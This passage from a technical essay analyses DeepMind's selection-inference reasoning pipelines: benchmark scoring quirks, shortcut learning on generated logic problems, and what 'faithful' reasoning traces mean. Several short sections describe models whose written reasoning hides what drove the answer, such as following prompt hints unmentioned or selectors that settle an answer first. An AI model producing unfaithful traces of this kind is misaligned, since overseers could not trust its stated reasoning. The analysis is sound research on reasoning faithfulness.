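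Creswell and colleagues point out that multiple choice is the easier setting. Guessing would average about 35% over the ten tasks (50% on ProofWriter, 25% on two of the bAbI tasks and about 17% on the other three). But the pipeline had the same advantage on ProofWriter, because its scoring rule also allowed only two answers.

### "False" by default

That rule made "False" the default whenever no inference matched the statement in the question, which is worth about 50% to a pipeline that proves nothing. If the pipeline never matches a false statement by mistake, then

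accuracy = ½ + ½ × share of true statements proved

The prompted pipeline averaged 57.93% on ProofWriter, which means that it proved only about 16% of the true statements.

In the appendix, Creswell and colleagues attribute the rule to the ProofWriter paper without justifying it. The rule suits closed-world questions, but their questions were open-world. They describe the pipeline as trying to derive the statement or its negation, but the scoring gives no credit for deriving the negation.

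The chain of thought is very unlikely to have had the same default, because it would then also have scored about 50%. Its printed ProofWriter examples end with a conclusion such as "Fiona is white", without a "true" or "false" label. The appendix explains how to turn such a conclusion into a label for the pipeline, but not for the chain of thought.

This affects the main result, because nearly all of the pipeline's lead over chain of thought comes from ProofWriter. If the ten tasks count equally and the ProofWriter averages cover all five depths, chain of thought averaged 2 × 41.32 − 15.73 = 66.9% on bAbI, and the pipeline averaged 59.6%. On that estimate, random guesses on ProofWriter would have raised chain of thought's overall average to about 58%, level with the pipeline's.

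The estimate is rough because one caption mentions 11 datasets instead of ten, and the ProofWriter averages may leave out depth zero. Under either reading, ProofWriter still accounts for at least 95% of the lead. The hand-checked bAbI traces give a different impression, since raters accepted 56% of the pipeline's inferences but only 38% of those in the chains of thought. Part of the difference may be because a chain can reach the right answer through a bad step.

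The bAbI deduction task is better evidence for separating selection from inference. The pipeline was the only method to answer every question correctly after five examples. The result is impressive, but it comes from one fairly easy task in which each question needs a single step.

### Fine-tuning the two modules

Fine-tuning the modules raised the pipeline's accuracy on ProofWriter to 78.95%, from 57.93% with prompting. The comparison is fair because the same default applied to both versions. By the formula above, the share of true statements proved rose from about 16% to 58%, although the program still set the number of steps from each problem's known depth.

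Creswell and colleagues compare the 78.95% only with prompted models. This comparison is less fair, because a pipeline trained on the task's data should do better than a model that wasn't. Even the much smaller RoBERTa had reached 99% on similar questions after training, though those questions were closed-world, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

### Results by depth

The second paper has much better baselines. Creswell and Shanahan used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's later Chinchilla family for every system, and fine-tuned all of them. Three of the systems write the whole proof in one generation:

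- Proof + Answer writes the proof and then the answer.
- EntailmentWriter + Answer does the same, but uses the proof format of the earlier EntailmentWriter model.
- Proof Only writes just the proof, and the halter then supplies the answer.

Creswell and Shanahan also combined Proof Only with their search. They tried two value functions for searching on ProofWriter, one trained on ProofWriter and the other on science questions.

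| System | Overall | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 53.5% | 50.4% | 55.3% | 52.2% | 56.0% |
| Proof + Answer | 65.4% | 70.9% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 60.4% |
| Proof Only, halter | 79.9% | 97.0% | 93.1% | 84.8% | 44.6% |
| Pipeline, halter | 78.3% | 98.3% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 38.4% |
| Proof Only, halter, search (science) | 85.0% | 99.2% | 96.2% | 91.4% | 54.9% |
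| Pipeline, halter, search (science) | 88.0% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 61.7% |
| Proof Only, halter, search (ProofWriter) | 85.4% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 90.3% | 56.8% |
| Pipeline, halter, search (ProofWriter) | 88.1% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 92.0% | 63.4% |

The 78.3% here is a much better result than the 78.95% from the first paper, because unfinished proofs now count as errors. A pipeline that proves nothing would score zero instead of 50%.

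The scoring favours the baselines this time, because Proof + Answer and EntailmentWriter + Answer always give an answer, and guessing alone would score 50%. EntailmentWriter + Answer scores barely above that 50%. A system that could solve 31% of the questions and guessed the rest would match Proof + Answer's 65.4%. Always answering also explains why Proof + Answer beats the pipeline without search at depth five. If the full pipeline guessed whenever it ran out of steps, it would score about 94% overall.

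### Ordinary science sentences

Creswell and Shanahan also tested these systems on EntailmentBankQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with distractors added in its Task 2 version. Unlike the original EntailmentBank task, EntailmentBankQA supplies only the question and the options, not the conclusion to prove, so the selection module has to look for useful premises without a target conclusion.

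| System | Task 1 | Task 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| Proof + Answer | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| Proof Only, halter | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| Pipeline, halter | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| Proof Only, halter, search | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Pipeline, halter, search | 83.2% | 72.9% |

The full pipeline's accuracy on Task 1 is fairly close to the 88.8% that the halter scored with reference proofs. Distractors lower the pipeline's accuracy by ten percentage points, and lower that of the version without search by more than 16. Choosing the premises is the hard part, as it was on ProofWriter.

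Proof + Answer scored 7.8% on Task 2, well below the 25% or so expected from guessing, since most of the questions have four options. Creswell and Shanahan attribute their baselines' poor answers to the models' inability to use the proofs they have written. That could reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, but shouldn't push it far below. Perhaps the longer context led the model to write proofs that never reached a valid option. Whatever the cause, the 7.8% is a weak baseline for judging the pipeline's 72.9%.

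### Which part earns the gain

The complete pipeline differs from Proof + Answer in having a halter, splitting the steps, and searching. Creswell and Shanahan also added the halter and the search to Proof Only, so we can separate the effects of the three. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Change | ProofWriter | Science, Task 1 | Science, Task 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
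| Let a halter answer instead of the one-pass model | +14.5 | +13.9 | +52.5 |
| Replace the one-pass proof with the pipeline, without search | −1.6 | −6.1 | −4.4 |
| Add search to the one-pass proof | +5.5 | +4.4 | +15.9 |
| Add search to the pipeline | +9.8 | +10.8 | +17.0 |
| Replace the one-pass proof with the pipeline, both with search | +2.7 | +0.3 | −3.3 |

The halter improves accuracy substantially on every dataset. On ProofWriter, its benefit is greater than the 14.5-point gain suggests, because it replaces a system that guesses with one that abstains. The 52.5-point gain on Task 2 overstates the benefit, because the 7.8% accuracy without the halter is unusual. Search also improves accuracy on every dataset, whichever way the proof is written.

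The split itself lowers accuracy on all three datasets when there is no search. With search, the pipeline leads on ProofWriter, ties on Task 1 and trails on Task 2. Creswell and Shanahan report no error ranges, so differences of two or three points may not be meaningful. They state in the abstract that the system outperforms baselines on final answers. This is true of the baselines that write their own answer, but the one-pass proof with the same halter and search is more accurate on Task 2.

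The case for the split is stronger on deep ProofWriter problems. At depth five, search adds 25 points to the pipeline's accuracy and 12 to that of the one-pass proof, turning the pipeline's six-point deficit into a lead of almost seven. One possible reason is that the value function was trained on negative examples from the pipeline's own inference module, so it may be better at recognising that module's mistakes. Another is that the pipeline fails many deep problems because it repeats steps, which is easy to fix by considering a second candidate.

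Creswell and Shanahan call the two searching systems similar on the science questions, and prefer the pipeline because its traces stay within the context. This is reasonable, and the numbers support it better than they support a claim that splitting the steps improves answers.

On ProofWriter, the pipeline scored 88.0% with the value function trained on science questions and 88.1% with the one trained on ProofWriter. With the one-pass proof, the science-trained function did slightly better at depths one to three. It was not trained on any ProofWriter problems, so it can't have learned peculiarities of the program that generates them. The modules that write the proofs could have, because they were trained on thousands of problems from the same generator that produced the test.

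### How a model can score well without deducing

A generator leaves patterns in its problems, and a trained model may learn those patterns instead of the logic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* with even simpler rule bases. Every problem is about one person, Alice, and has between 5 and 30 adjectives, some facts ("Alice is happy"), and rules with one to three conditions. The question is whether Alice has a given property, and the answer is "False" if the premises don't prove it.

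Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to answer in a single pass. They also worked out by hand a set of parameters with which its first layer reads the problem and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. BERT with these parameters solved every problem up to depth ten, so it is large enough for the task.

They then checked whether training would find such a solution, using problems generated in two ways. The rules-first method draws random facts and rules and then computes which properties Alice has. The labels-first method randomly decides which properties she has and then draws facts and rules consistent with them. Both methods can produce every possible problem, but with different frequencies. Each training set came from a collection of 560,000 problems.

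| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
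| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

When BERT was trained on problems generated by one of two methods, it did very well on new problems from that method but often little better than guessing on problems from the other. Training on both didn't solve this, because a small change to one of the methods brought the failure back. If a model had learned to deduce, its accuracy would not depend on how often each kind of problem occurs.

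The simplest clue to whether a statement is provable is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements tend to be provable when there are many rules. In the rules-first problems, about 50% of the answers were "True" with 38 rules, and 93% with 80. The number of facts works the same way. A third clue is the average rule length, since a rule with more conditions is harder to satisfy.

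BERT used the number of rules to predict the answer. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the test so that this number was no longer predictive, BERT's accuracy at depth six fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. Balancing the training data in the same way raised depth-six accuracy on the labels-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%.

Removing several clues by this method soon requires generating too many problems. Suppose a share *p* of the problems with some feature have the answer "True", where *p* is more than half. To make the two answers equally common, we must discard "True" problems until a share 2(1 − *p*) of the original set remains, so the generator must produce 1 / (2(1 − *p*)) times as many problems. For problems with 15 facts, *p* is about 91% and the factor is 5.5. The factor rises to 20 if we also fix the average rule length, and to 56 if we fix the number of rules as well.

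### Whether ProofWriter has the same weakness

The number of rules, like any other feature of the context alone, can't help a model answer the ProofWriter questions that the two DeepMind papers used. Each context comes with a statement and its negation, exactly one of which is true, so "true" and "false" are equally common answers for every context.

Clues that connect the context with the question can reveal the answer. In the Harry problem, the only rule with a conclusion about being quiet is "If someone is round then they are quiet". The facts don't state whether Harry is quiet, but with the "Unknown" questions removed, either "Harry is quiet" or "Harry is not quiet" must be provable. The proof has to end with that rule, so "Harry is not quiet" must be false. We can work this out without knowing anything else about Harry.

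The same trick correctly answers all seven ProofWriter problems that Creswell and colleagues print with depth-two and depth-three traces. It fails when some rules conclude that things are cold and others conclude that they are not, as in one of the prompt examples. It would also be unreliable if the "Unknown" questions were left in, because Harry may not meet the conditions of a rule about being quiet. Removing those questions therefore made the benchmark easier for reasons unrelated to deduction.

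Creswell and Shanahan suspected that Proof + Answer was doing something like this. When they withheld the facts and left only the rules, it still answered 61.2% of the questions correctly.

The pipeline can't use the trick as directly, because the halter can't answer without an inference. But a trained selection module can pick a rule because its conclusion matches the question, and an inference module can then copy that conclusion without checking the rule's conditions. We would expect such a pair of modules to produce invalid traces like the three among the ten that the value function scored highest. The prompted pipeline is less likely to do this, since five examples are too few to learn much about the generator of the rule bases.

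### Later attempts to remove the clues

*To See the Unseen* (2026) removes some clues to the answer without discarding millions of problems. It generates problems in much the same way as the rules-first method, but chooses the question after the context and picks a true statement half of the time. This balances the answers for nearly every context, so the numbers of rules and facts no longer help predict the answer, but clues that involve the question remain.

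Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, measured how well different features predict the answer in rules-first problems. The answer had a correlation of 0.28 with the number of rules and 0.43 with the number of times the property in question appears. They then added near-copies of the problems that have the opposite answer. To make a provable statement unprovable, for example, their program deletes facts or rules and adds others that keep the problem looking much the same. In the combined data, the two correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.08.

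Vompa and Tammet trained small models on rules-first problems and tested them on labels-first ones. At the depths seen in training, the near-copies raised direct-answer accuracy by about seven points for models trained on both direct answers and written steps, but made no clear difference for models trained on direct answers alone. Without the clues, those models may have had too little to learn from.

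Networks with up to 128 layers eventually answered directly about as well as they did with written steps, but only on problems no deeper than those they had trained on. On deeper problems, written steps still worked better. This is encouraging for the general idea behind the pipeline, but neither DeepMind paper tests deeper problems than its modules trained on. In both papers, the modules trained on steps from problems of every depth from one to five, and the final tests used the same depths. Tafjord and colleagues had tested their own system more strictly, training it on problems up to depth three and testing it at depth five.

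In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) use the results of Zhang and colleagues to argue that we should judge deduction by a model's largest error over all well-formed problems, because a valid rule has no exceptions. An ordinary test estimates the model's average error over the problems that a generator tends to produce. That average can be low even if the model fails completely on problems that the generator rarely produces.

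That standard is demanding, and no finite set of test questions can show that a model meets it. But the distinction applies to the inference module's 99.9% at depth five, an average that leaves out invalid selections like the one about Erin. A simple way to find out how much of the 88.1% depends on such gaps would be to train the modules on ProofWriter as before, then test them on rule bases generated with the same sentences but different frequencies, including some where no rule's conclusion reveals the answer.

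## What faithful reasoning means in these papers

The two DeepMind papers recommend their pipelines as much for the reasoning traces as for the answers. Creswell and colleagues call their traces "causal", while Creswell and Shanahan call the later system's reasoning "faithful". "Causal" describes how an answer is produced, and "faithful" mostly describes whether the argument for it is valid.

### From "causal" to "faithful"

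In the first paper, a trace is causal if each step "follows from, and depends on, the previous step". Creswell and colleagues contrast this with post-hoc rationalisation, where a model writes its explanation after the answer or alongside it, so the answer doesn't depend on the explanation. They place chain of thought somewhere between the two, because the reasoning comes first but the model doesn't have to use it. In their pipeline, the inference module receives only the selection and the answer comes from the inferences, so the model can't bypass the selection.

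The definition is too strict if taken literally. In the trace about Greg the lion, the second inference was based on a white lion and used nothing from the first, which was about swans. Proofs with several branches also contain steps that don't depend on the previous one. The important requirement is that each step uses only given statements and earlier conclusions, which the second paper defines precisely.

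The claim about bypassing is weaker on ProofWriter, where the program's default answer of "False" could come from a trace that had proved nothing.

Creswell and Shanahan define a faithful reasoner as a system "whose underlying computations mirror standard definitions of logical validity". They point out that earlier papers used the term informally.

### The four definitions

1. A step is a pair ⟨*s*, *i*⟩, where the selection *s* is a set of statements and the inference *i* is one statement.
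2. A trace is a pair ⟨*C*, *T*⟩, where *C* is the original context and *T* is a sequence of steps ⟨*s*₀, *i*₀⟩, ⟨*s*₁, *i*₁⟩, …, ⟨*s*ₙ, *i*ₙ⟩.
3. A trace is connected if and only if, for every step ⟨*s*ₖ, *i*ₖ⟩ and every statement *q* ∈ *s*ₖ, either *q* ∈ *C* or *q* = *i*ⱼ for some *j* < *k*. In other words, every selected statement is a given premise or the conclusion of an earlier step.
4. A trace is valid if it is connected and, in every step, *i* follows logically from *s*.

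Every inference in a valid trace therefore follows from the original context *C*. The first selection contains only statements from *C*, so *i*₀ follows from *C*. If all the inferences before step *k* follow from *C*, then so does everything in *s*ₖ, and so does *i*ₖ. If the premises are true, the last inference must also be true, however long the trace is.

The fourth definition covers only deduction. "Lions are often white" doesn't follow logically from one white lion, so the bAbI induction traces can't be valid in the second paper's sense, though they can be causal in the first paper's sense.

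Even the first example in Creswell and Shanahan's paper doesn't meet the definition. The question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The pipeline combines the statement that an airport runway is a kind of pathway with the statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and concludes that more runways usually mean less congestion. The conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't follow, because what is usually true of pathways need not be usually true of runways. Most birds can fly and penguins are birds, for example, but penguins can't fly. The definition suits ProofWriter much better than school science.

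### Four traces about Harry

The question in the Harry problem is whether "Harry is not quiet" is true. Here are four traces that a system might produce for it, with the rules slightly reworded:

| Trace | Selections and inferences | Connected | Every inference follows | Reaches "Harry is quiet" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Young people are nice, Harry is young: Harry is nice. Nice people are round, Harry is nice: Harry is round. Round people are quiet, Harry is round: Harry is quiet. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
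| B | Round people are quiet, Harry is young: Harry is quiet. | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | Round people are quiet, Harry is round: Harry is quiet. | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Red, big people are nice, Bob is red, Bob is big: Bob is nice. Nice people are round, Bob is nice: Bob is round. Round people are quiet, Bob is round: Bob is quiet. | Yes | Yes | No |

Traces A and D are valid. Trace B uses only given premises, but its inference doesn't follow because being young doesn't make Harry round. The Erin step is a real example of this mistake. Trace C draws a correct conclusion from a made-up premise. "Harry is round" happens to be true, but it is neither given nor inferred in an earlier step.

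A, B and C would all pass an answer check because they lead to "False". Under the definition of validity, B and C are invalid, but D is valid even though it proves something about the wrong person. None of the four definitions mentions the question, so a trace can be valid but useless for answering it. The pipeline relies on the selection module, the value function and the halter to keep the trace relevant.

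### What the design guarantees, encourages and assumes

Creswell and Shanahan's method guarantees that traces are connected, provided that the selection model writes its labels in the expected form. A label can refer only to a given premise or an earlier inference, so a selection could not include trace C's made-up premise. The guarantee holds even if the model reasons badly, because random labels in that form would also produce connected traces.

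The methods in these papers encourage correct inferences but do not guarantee them. The inference module is trained on correct examples and is not given the question, and the value function filters out some bad steps. The papers acknowledge that the module may still draw a nonsensical conclusion from two unrelated statements, so trace B remains possible.

The paper describes the pipeline as "guaranteed to produce valid reasoning traces" if the individual steps are correct. This is true but adds little to the guarantee of connectedness, because a connected trace with correct steps is valid by definition. In a table comparing the pipeline with other systems, the paper uses a weaker version of the fourth definition, which requires only an "incentive" to make correct inferences, and credits the pipeline with valid reasoning.

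*Logic-LM* (2023) makes a similar conditional claim. Its language model translates a problem into a symbolic language, and a conventional solver then derives the answer. The reasoning is "guaranteed to be faithful" if the translation is correct. The solver can't make a step like the one in trace B, so only the translation is in doubt. The selection-inference pipeline, by contrast, relies on a language model to get every inference right.

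Creswell and Shanahan also write that the pipeline's answers follow logically from the context "under certain assumptions". This holds only if the halter interprets the last inference correctly. The trace about wave and tidal energy reached a useful conclusion, but the halter chose the wrong answer.

Both papers assume that the context contains enough premises to answer the question. If we deleted "Harry is young", the pipeline could still produce valid traces about Bob, but no valid trace could answer the question about Harry. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that users will rarely have such a complete context, and leave retrieving premises to future work. Validity also doesn't require the premises to be true, so a valid trace can lead from a false premise to a false answer.

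### Does the answer depend directly on the question?

The definitions describe a finished argument, but Creswell and Shanahan's claim about "underlying computations" also concerns how the system produces it. They support that part with a diagram of which inputs each output depends on. For their pipeline, it shows this chain:

question, context → selection → inference → answer

According to the caption, the paper's system is the only one in the comparison whose answer does not depend directly on the question. The question still affects the answer through the selection, as it must for the answer to be relevant.

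The diagram leaves out the halter's use of the question. On science questions, the halter reads the question when it decides whether to stop, but not when it chooses the answer. The question can therefore directly affect which inference the answer is based on. This effect is narrow, because the halter can't write a new inference and, with a limit of five steps, has at most five to choose from.

On ProofWriter, the halter has access to the question when it answers, so the caption is wrong for this dataset. Two of the printed traces use the rule that the bald eagle is not kind if someone eats it and the fact that the cat eats the bald eagle to conclude that the bald eagle is not kind. The pipeline answered "True" for the statement "The bald eagle is not kind" and "False" for "The bald eagle is kind". Since the traces are identical, the difference in answers must come from the question.

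Any system that answers "True" or "False" needs this link, because its answer depends on which statement it is evaluating. The link is fairly harmless because the question alone doesn't reveal the answer.

Search also lets the question influence the answer through the value function. The only modules that receive both the question and the context return labels or a score, never an answer. On ProofWriter, the halter receives the question but not the premises, so it can't derive the answer from them.

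### The usual meaning of "faithful"

In interpretability research, the study of how models reach their outputs, "faithful" has a different meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents how the model made the prediction, the judge may trust it for the wrong reasons.

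An explanation can be faithful in this sense and still describe bad reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness with human-provided correct answers, because an explanation should work just as well when the model is wrong. Comparing a trace with a reference proof therefore tests the quality of the argument, but not whether the model used it. The first paper's "causal" is closer to this meaning than the second paper's "faithful".

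Recent work on chains of thought mostly uses "faithful" in the interpretability sense. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness from validity. A trace is faithful if it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct and consistent with each other. They suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

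Other researchers look for influences that the trace leaves out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their chain of thought. There is some disagreement about what such tests show. Nwadike and colleagues cite an argument by Zaman and Srivastava (2025) that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even if the model never mentions it, so an incomplete trace can still help produce the answer.

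The prompt for one of the models in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's definition and lists two failures to avoid: including reasoning that the model didn't use, and leaving out something that affected the answer. The selection-inference pipeline prevents part of the second failure, because unselected premises can't affect an inference. It doesn't block knowledge from training, which probably helped the inference module correct its mistake about the sun and the earth.

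### Measuring whether information bypasses the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, come closest to the 2022 diagram. In their account, information should flow from the prompt to the chain of thought and then to the answer, with no shortcut from the prompt to the answer. They set three requirements:

- Sufficiency: the trace determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty *H*(answer | trace) is low.
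- Completeness: once we know the trace, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so *I*(prompt; answer | trace) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

The bald eagle traces show that these measures depend on what we count as the answer. The same trace goes with "True" for one question and "False" for the other. If the two questions are equally likely, *H*(answer | trace) is one bit, the maximum for a two-way answer. Adding the question removes this uncertainty, so *I*(prompt; answer | trace) is also one bit. On these figures, the pipeline fails both sufficiency and completeness as badly as possible. But if we count the proved statement, "The bald eagle is not kind", as the answer, both figures fall to zero.

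Jia and colleagues also try to remove the shortcut through training. One of their methods prevents the answer from attending directly to the prompt during training, but the model can still use the whole prompt when it generates text. The 2022 pipeline instead uses separate calls to withhold information every time it runs.

### Passing one standard and failing the other

Suppose the pipeline produced trace B, in which the inference module received "Round people are quiet" and "Harry is young" and generated "Harry is quiet", which the halter turned into "False". The trace accurately records which statements led to the answer, so it is faithful in the interpretability sense, at least at the level of whole calls, but it is invalid because "Harry is quiet" does not follow from the two statements.

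Suppose a one-pass model uses the trick from the previous section. Only one rule has a conclusion about being quiet, so the model settles on "False" without checking whether Harry meets the rule's condition. It then writes trace A, which is valid but unfaithful in the interpretability sense, because the model would have given the same answer without the trace.

Under the four definitions, this second case is indistinguishable from a pipeline that actually used trace A, because the written steps are identical. Creswell and Shanahan's notion of faithful reasoning therefore needs both the definitions, which set the standard for the argument, and the diagram, which is meant to ensure that the answer comes from that argument.

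### The selector can decide first

Separating the selection and inference calls doesn't show what happens inside each one. The selection module reads the question and the whole context, so it could work out or guess an answer and then choose premises that lead to it. The trace would show the chosen premises but not why the module chose them.

Researchers had already raised this objection to an older kind of model with a similar split, in which a selector picks words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation if those words were provably the predictor's only input. The inference module meets the same standard.

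Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe how the selected words can be a predictor's only input and still not explain the decision. A selector could first decide whether a review is positive, then pass on the first word if it is and the first two words if it isn't. The predictor could then recover the decision by counting words. This would be harder to notice if the selector instead chose the most positive or most negative words in the review, because those would look like a reasonable explanation.

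Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between these two failures. In a "Trojan explanation", the selection contains a code, such as the number of words selected. A "dominant selector" bases its decision on one part of the text, then passes on a different part that will lead the predictor to the same decision. They trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. It did better than chance, so the positions carried some information about the decision, although the predictor may not have used that information.

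A hidden code is unlikely in the 2022 pipeline. The inference module was trained separately, on reference selections, so it could not have learned a code that only the selection module used.

The selection model is more likely to dominate. Its training targets include each step's conclusion, so it learns which conclusion a selection should lead to. In the bAbI problem about rhinos, choosing the green rhino over the two white ones effectively settled the answer before the inference module ran.

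### Why a valid proof limits the damage

One reply is that Creswell and Shanahan's claim is about the trace, and doesn't require us to understand what happens inside each call. A mathematician may guess a theorem before looking for a proof, but we judge the proof by its steps. Similarly, a reader can check trace A without knowing why the model chose its premises.

I think this is a good reply for deduction. A consistent context can't imply both that Harry is quiet and that he isn't. Every inference in a valid trace follows from the context, so a biased selector can waste steps or prevent the pipeline from finding an answer, but it can't make a valid trace reach a false conclusion from true premises.

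The reply depends on the inferences being valid, which the design encourages but does not guarantee. Suppose we add the rule "If someone is cold then they are not quiet" to the Harry problem. A selector biased towards "Harry is not quiet" could pick this rule together with "Harry is young". If the inference module then copies the rule's conclusion without checking its condition, the pipeline will reach the wrong answer through a connected trace. A careful reader could still spot the mistake, because both premises are in the trace.

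The reply is weaker for induction and for loosely worded science questions, where different premises can support different answers. This matters because one of Creswell and Shanahan's motivations is to let users tell whether an answer came from a model's possibly biased prior beliefs or from correct reasoning with relevant knowledge. Even when a trace shows that the reasoning is correct, those beliefs may have determined which premises the model used.

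More recent work often separates these levels. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. Researchers can assess behavioural faithfulness from the traces, but mechanistic faithfulness requires evidence from interventions showing that the trace causes the action. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses "mechanistic faithfulness" for the link between a model's internal computation and its trace. The 2022 diagram shows which text each call receives, but it provides no evidence about the computation inside a call.

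Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone tests it. The pipeline's code establishes what input each module receives, but only experiments can determine how much the modules rely on that input rather than on shortcuts or knowledge from training.

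## Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

To test how their system used its traces, Creswell and Shanahan checked them for invented premises, changed the context to see whether the answers changed, and compared the traces with reference proofs. Creswell and colleagues had earlier rated traces by hand. Later researchers have mostly edited the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed, a test that neither DeepMind paper includes.

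### Made-up facts

A reader can repeat this test by looking up each selected statement in the context and among the earlier inferences. If any statement is in neither, the trace contains a made-up fact and isn't connected. The table shows the share of science problems on which Creswell and Shanahan found a made-up fact.

| System | Task 2 (with distractors) | Task 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof + Answer | 60% | 10% |
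| Proof Only, halter, search | 40% | 18% |
| Proof Only, halter | 23% | 15% |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 0% | 3% |
| Pipeline, halter | 0% | 1% |
| Pipeline, halter, search | 0% | 1% |

The two systems with the lowest rates both write labels instead of sentences, so the test mainly confirms that labels work. It also changes how we should read the accuracy results on Task 2. The one-pass proof with search was slightly more accurate than the pipeline there, but 40% of its proofs used a premise that was not in the context. Language models learn a lot of school science in training, so such a premise can be true. A true one may well help the model reach the right answer, but that answer no longer rests on the context alone.

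Search made invented premises more common in the one-pass proofs, raising the rate on Task 2 from 23% to 40%. I suspect the cause is the value function's training. Its negative examples replaced a premise with another statement from the same context, so it never learned to reject an invented one.

On ProofWriter, the rate was at most 4% for every system at every depth, and usually zero. Its facts are arbitrary, so memorized knowledge doesn't help a model, and its uniform sentences are easy to copy. The test therefore can't distinguish between the systems on that dataset.

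The test also does not detect invented conclusions. In one ProofWriter trace, EntailmentWriter combined the rule that anything that chases the mouse is big with the fact that the cow chases the mouse, and generated the conclusion that the cow chases the cow. Both premises are in the context, so the step passes. The conclusion then counts as an earlier inference, so later steps can use it and still pass.

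*GRACE* (2026) describes a broader check, in which a model labels every step of a trace as faithful or unfaithful to the context. A faithful step contains only claims that the context supports or implies, so the cow's step would fail. The Erin step is harder to classify because "Erin is white" follows from the context as a whole but not from the statements selected for it. To catch that error, the checker should receive only the selected statements, as the inference module does.

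### Premises from another problem

For the science questions, Creswell and Shanahan replaced the context with one from a different problem. A system that reasons from its context should now fail, while one that answers from memory should do about as well as before.

| System | Correct context | Wrong context | Wrong as a share of correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline, halter | 72.4% | 9.4% | 13% |
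| Proof + Answer | 64.6% | 30.0% | 46% |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 50.0% | 23.0% | 46% |

The paper's text gives the pipeline's share as less than 12.5%. Dividing 9.4 by 72.4 gives 13.0%, but the difference is too small to matter.

It matters more that the pipeline can abstain and the two baselines can't. Guessing would score about 25%, so EntailmentWriter's 23.0% is no better than chance and Proof + Answer's 30.0% is only a little better. The baselines therefore show little sign of answering from memory. They may have guessed when the context was useless.

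The pipeline could also have guessed, but on fewer questions. If it had answered 38% of the questions by picking options at random, it would have scored about 9.4%. Its low score is therefore not evidence that its answers came from the trace. The score does suggest that the halter usually refused to answer from irrelevant inferences, which is useful in itself. Separating the effect of these refusals from the effect of using the trace would require reporting how many questions each system answered and how accurate those answers were.

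### Rules without facts

The ProofWriter version of the test is more informative. Creswell and Shanahan kept the rules and deleted all the facts. A rule such as "Young people are nice" supports no conclusion without the fact that someone is young, so no valid trace can answer any of the questions, and the right response is always "Unknown".

The pipeline returned "Unknown" for 69.7% of the questions, which means that it answered the other 30.3%. It was correct on 29.5% of all questions, so the accuracy of the answers it gave was

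29.5 / 30.3 ≈ 97%

Only about 0.8% of all questions got a wrong answer. This is far too accurate for guessing on true-or-false questions.

On ProofWriter, the halter receives no premises, and the answer can't be determined from the question alone. The information behind these answers must therefore have come through the inference. In that sense, the test supports the claim that the pipeline uses its trace.

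On nearly a third of the questions, the answer depended on a trace that can't have been a valid argument for it. The traces were connected, because the selected statements were all rules from the context, but a definite fact about an individual doesn't follow from rules alone. Either the inference module drew a conclusion that its selection didn't support, or the halter accepted an inference that didn't settle the question.

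The problem about the bald eagle suggests how this happens. Its only rule is "If someone eats the bald eagle then the bald eagle is not kind", so without the facts, the selection module can pick only this rule. If the inference module copies the rule's conclusion, it writes "the bald eagle is not kind", and the halter answers correctly. In the Harry problem, none of the rules mentions Harry. The inference module doesn't receive the question either, so his name is missing from its input, and the pipeline should run out of steps. If this explanation is right, most of the 30.3% should come from problems whose rules name the individual in the question. Anyone with the traces could check this by sorting them according to whether the rules name that individual.

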